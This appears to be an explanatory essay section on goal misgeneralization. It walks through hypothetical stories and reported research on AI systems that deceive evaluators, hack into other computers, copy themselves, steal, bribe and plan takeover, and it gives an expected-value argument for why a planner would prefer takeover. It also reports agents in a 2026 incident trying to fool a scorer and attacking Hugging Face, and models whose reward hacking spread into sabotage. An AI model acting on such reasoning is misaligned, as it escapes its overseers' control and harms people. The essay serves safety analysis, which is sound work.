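A change of date can also stop training from carrying over. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models to fail in this way. They first taught a small model two patterns of response. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. Rewarding correct answers to questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but cut it to zero on identical questions labelled B, even though the model could still answer them. In a version with years as labels, training on tasks from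 2025 did not help with tasks from 2026 or 2027. The researchers planted these failures and warn that natural ones may look different, so the experiment does not show how often a change of date would cause a natural failure.

Shah and colleagues add that in a world with many powerful AI systems, a change in one fixed feature could make a few of them fail. Those failures would make the world even less like the training data, causing more systems to fail. They take this idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, in which the initial shock might be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Christiano's cascade also involves systems that seek influence and would be hard to remove afterwards, whereas Alice's assistant has only the goal of booking restaurants.

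In a simple model, the claim depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below 1, one failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, including the first. That is two when R = 0.5 and ten when R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable systems or people intervene. The paper gives no reason to expect R to be high or low.

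One bad restaurant booking would hardly disturb any other system. Millions of copies of the same assistant would be more dangerous because they could all fail at once and fill restaurants during an epidemic. Systems that forecast hospital demand might then face conditions unlike any in their training data. People could lower R by switching systems off or retraining them if they noticed in time. Shah and colleagues suggest varying fixed features and measuring what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization, which would at least indicate how often the first failures might occur.

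## The coding system that wants its work merged

The third scenario in *Goal Misgeneralization* concerns a system that writes software. The scenario also starts from a modest goal, but it ends with theft, bribery and perhaps world domination. Programmers on a shared project usually propose changes to the main copy of the code by submitting a pull request, which contains the changes and a description of what they do. Someone else reviews the pull request and, if it is good enough, clicks a "merge" button to add the changes to the main copy.

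In the story, a company wants AI to write pull requests. A person describes a feature, the system asks about anything unclear, and then it writes the code. The company gives it internet access so that it can look up programming questions. Training has three stages:

1. Programmers compare two of the system's pull requests and pick the one that implements the feature better, taking account of style, tests and comments. They merge the ones that are good enough.
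2. The company uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which pull requests programmers prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system until its pull requests score highly with the reward model.

The system adds features far faster and more cheaply than expert programmers could, and it begins to suggest entire new applications, so people use it more and more widely. However, its actual goal is to get people to click "merge" on its pull requests, and so far the best way to do that has been to write useful code.

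The system also learns from the internet that it is a neural network, that AI researchers monitor it, and that they would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic. It then finds a better plan, which is to break into other computers and run copies of itself there once it is confident that its overseers will not notice. The copies steal billions of dollars and use the money to bribe people to click "merge" on pull requests, whose contents no longer matter. Anyone who tries to stop this has their bank account emptied and is harassed wherever they have an online presence. A more ambitious system might wait until it had the technology to take over the world, which would get it even more clicks.

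Shah and colleagues expect that the story "is quite implausible and will not happen as written", but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Any story with this many specific steps is unlikely to come true exactly, so the caveat is a smaller concession than it sounds. Still, being unable to rule out a catastrophe gives little reason to expect one. The step from wanting clicks to stealing money is the one that most needs an argument.

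### Why wanting clicks could lead to theft

Shah gave a general argument for that step in *Threat Model Literature Review*, the survey that accompanied the DeepMind team's consensus account of AI catastrophe. The argument, called "program search", treats training as a very crude procedure that starts with random settings θ, changes them slightly at random, keeps each change that improves the system's performance on its task, and repeats this a huge number of times. Real training is much more efficient, but Shah claims that the two would have similar safety properties, provided that the search is large, the feedback is frequent and detailed, the range of possible programs is wide, and the task demands powerful capabilities.

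Such a search should favour programs that plan, because planning helps with so many tasks. An ideal planner would do the following:

1. List every possible plan.
2. Predict the consequences of each plan.
3. Score the consequences with some metric M.
4. Carry out the plan with the highest score.

No computer could work through every possible plan, so Shah expects training to find something that approximates the planner's choices. M can also differ from what the training process measured. The danger arises when M differs greatly from what people want and is "resource-unbounded", meaning a system with many more resources could score much higher on it.

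Shah's example is a planner that scores plans by how many paperclips they produce. It could print gibberish forever, which would produce none. It could spend its designers' money on a million paperclips, but they would then notice and switch it off. Or it could do what people want while secretly looking for a way to escape their control, then later make an astronomical number of paperclips. The third plan scores highest, even though M contains nothing about power, because people who were still in control would use the resources for something other than paperclips.

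The same calculation applies to merges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work would bring the system 10,000 merges a year for ten years, or 100,000 in total. A successful takeover would bring 10 billion, and a failed one would bring none. The system would then prefer a takeover if its chance of success were better than one in 100,000, because it would get more merges on average than from honest work. Waiting may be better still, because the system keeps collecting merges while its chances improve. This would explain why the system in the story holds back until it is confident.

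The result is very different if the system only wants its current pull request merged, because a takeover can then bring at most one merge. If honest work succeeds 95% of the time, a takeover would have to succeed more often than that to be worth trying. The system might still offer a small bribe that raised its chances to 99%, but it would have no reason to gamble on a takeover.

The biggest gap in the story is probably that Shah and colleagues do not explain why the system would learn a goal about all future clicks on the merge button. The reward model scores individual pull requests, so a goal limited to the current one fits the training data just as well. The system might also have no long-range goal, only habits that tended to get its work merged. Such a system might write code that looks better than it is, but it would have no use for billions of dollars.

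The survey also notes that the argument needs more support for the claim that training would produce this kind of planning. It adds that the takeover plan is more complicated than the others, which makes the system less likely to consider it, although many dangerous plans can be described briefly.

But a planner can come into conflict with its overseers even without a grand goal. *AGI safety course workbook*, by Shah and Krakovna, applies the same four steps to a robot that gets a point for every box it pushes into a hole. Its designers want only one box in the hole and have installed a security camera as a precaution. If someone watching would stop the robot after the first box, blocking the camera would help it score more. The example involves no machine learning, so it supports the claim about planners but not the claim that training produces them.

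### Cotra's story about imperfect feedback

In July 2022, three months before the paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra published a longer story with a similar ending. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks, including programming, games and business advice. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models possible, that this kind of training can produce a model that can automate scientific research, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Under those assumptions, she considers a takeover more likely than not. She does not necessarily believe the assumptions about racing and precautions, but wanted to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover.

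Alex's evaluators make mistakes, and Alex learns to exploit them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. More careful evaluators would change which deceptions earned reward, but Alex would still earn the most by deceiving them wherever it could. After its release, copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow. Alex then takes control, either to secure its own rewards or to pursue some other goal. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalised it, Alex might learn to be more patient.

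By the 2022 paper's definitions, much of this is specification gaming, because the feedback rewards lies. Human feedback is rarely perfect, so the early part of Cotra's story is easier to believe than the merge story, in which the system learns the wrong goal even though the feedback is always right. *Threat Model Literature Review* credits Cotra with a strong case for risk under "pessimistic (but not implausible)" assumptions. In both stories, though, the takeover depends on the model having goals that reach far beyond its immediate task.

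### Outer or inner misalignment?

If the feedback was correct throughout, the merge story meets the paper's three conditions: the system can write good pull requests, it stops doing so, and its behaviour fits the goal of getting clicks. But researchers do not classify such cases consistently. Shah found this when he gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a short quiz asking whether two failures were outer misalignment (the training feedback was wrong) or inner misalignment (the system generalized badly from it).

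In the first version, programmers check an AI system's pull requests, merge the useful ones and reward the system for them. They make no mistakes during training. Once in use, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to merge useless code all day. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. In the second version, the system had also noticed it was in training, and wrote useful code to trick people while it was already planning to take over. Almost all of the researchers called this inner misalignment.

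These answers conflict, because the second version describes the same scenario as the first in more detail. Anyone who thinks the second is clearly inner misalignment should call the first either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

According to Shah, the usual definitions leave the designers' objective unclear. If the objective was how well a pull request implements the feature, as judged by a programmer, then the system departed from it and the failure is inner. If it was the probability that a programmer clicks "merge", then forced clicks satisfy it perfectly and the failure is outer. Both objectives gave the same rewards in training. Choosing between them requires deciding what reward people would have given for a forced click, which never happened in training. CoinRun avoids this problem because code computes its reward, so everyone agrees what the reward would have been in a situation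 that never arose.

If the only criterion is whether the feedback given in training was bad, both versions are inner misalignment. The 2022 paper's approach is similar, but Shah saw no good way to decide how much bad feedback makes a failure outer misalignment. He concluded that the terms "inner" and "outer" are more useful for planning how to build a safe system than for classifying failures.

One commenter objected that designers often can find out what reward they would have given, by asking the raters or running the reward model. The commenter thought the real problem was that a reward nobody gave cannot have influenced the system, so it makes no sense to classify the failure by it. This is right about what caused the failure, but a hypothetical reward still indicates whether further training in the new situation would correct the system or make it worse. Another commenter called both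 versions inner misalignment, because training never rewarded anything the programmers did not want. A third commenter thought that training a system on pull requests at all was partly an outer failure, because it taught the system about pull requests and not about right and wrong.

The quiz also changes the source of the system's reward, which affects the answer. In the quiz, the reward comes with the merge, whereas in the paper it comes from a reward model that evaluates the pull request itself. A bribe does not improve the code, so a good reward model would still give useless code a low score. This makes the paper's version a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. It also makes the system's goal harder to explain, because the system was never rewarded for merges, which merely tended to follow good work.

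### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

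OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the specified way, which the test's creators had not intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that one agent had improvised. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

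Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how it worked. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 were interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or login credentials. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

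Much of this resembles the merge story. The agents pursued a passing score, a sign of success, by means their instructions ruled out, and they acquired access and computing resources that might be useful later. They also knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none alerted anyone.

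The differences are also large. The agents did not steal billions or bribe anyone, and OpenAI had launched them, whereas the system in the story secretly copies itself. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, which a system that cared only about its own score would not do. Ethical objections also stopped them occasionally. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. One agent submitted a malicious pull request to Hugging Face to gain access. It did not need the request merged, and the misleading description included the words "do not merge".

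The agents also made little apparent effort to hide from people. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another, but these were small tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid human detection. However, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that model.

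Calling the incident goal misgeneralization would be premature, because that depends on the feedback the models received in training, which the investigation did not cover. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If they earned reward by using the boards to cheat, the feedback was wrong and the failure was at least partly specification gaming. An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

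The impossible tasks raise another difficulty, because the 2022 definition requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. No agent could have done so on those tasks if the goal was to retrieve the flag through the specified weakness, but agents probably could have if the goal was to try and then report honestly that the task was impossible. Whether the definition applies therefore depends on how one words the goal, much as in Shah's quiz.

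In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra compares the incident with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier and writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. This is a personal judgement, and it assumes that agents will come to want such an operation. The incident is better evidence about agents' abilities than about their motives. Hundreds of agents coordinated a complicated attack over several days, so it is no longer plausible to dismiss the merge story by arguing that AI systems cannot plan or cooperate well enough.

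### When cheating in training spreads

Jonathan Uesato, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later worked on an experiment that bears on how a coding system might acquire worse goals. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), he and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in similar conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

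Researchers have since found the same link between cheating and wider misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly at about the time models learned to cheat, while models that never learned to cheat showed no rise. This comparison alone does not prove that cheating caused the rise, since the two groups might have differed in other ways. Models whose training prompts presented cheating as acceptable provide stronger evidence, because they behaved about as well in other respects as models that had never learned to cheat.

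The researchers also tried to get this benefit without the prompts by training a model on artificial documents so that it would believe cheating was compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief more often than the original model did, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but the training did not prevent the wider misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can seem to work while hiding such misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

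These experiments do not fit neatly into either of the 2022 paper's categories. The feedback was wrong because it rewarded cheating, but it never rewarded sabotage. The sabotage came from how the model generalized, and changing the training prompt was enough to alter that. A coding system could develop similar behavior if its reward model occasionally gave bad code a high score, which is much easier to imagine than a system that commits crimes after being trained on perfectly correct feedback.
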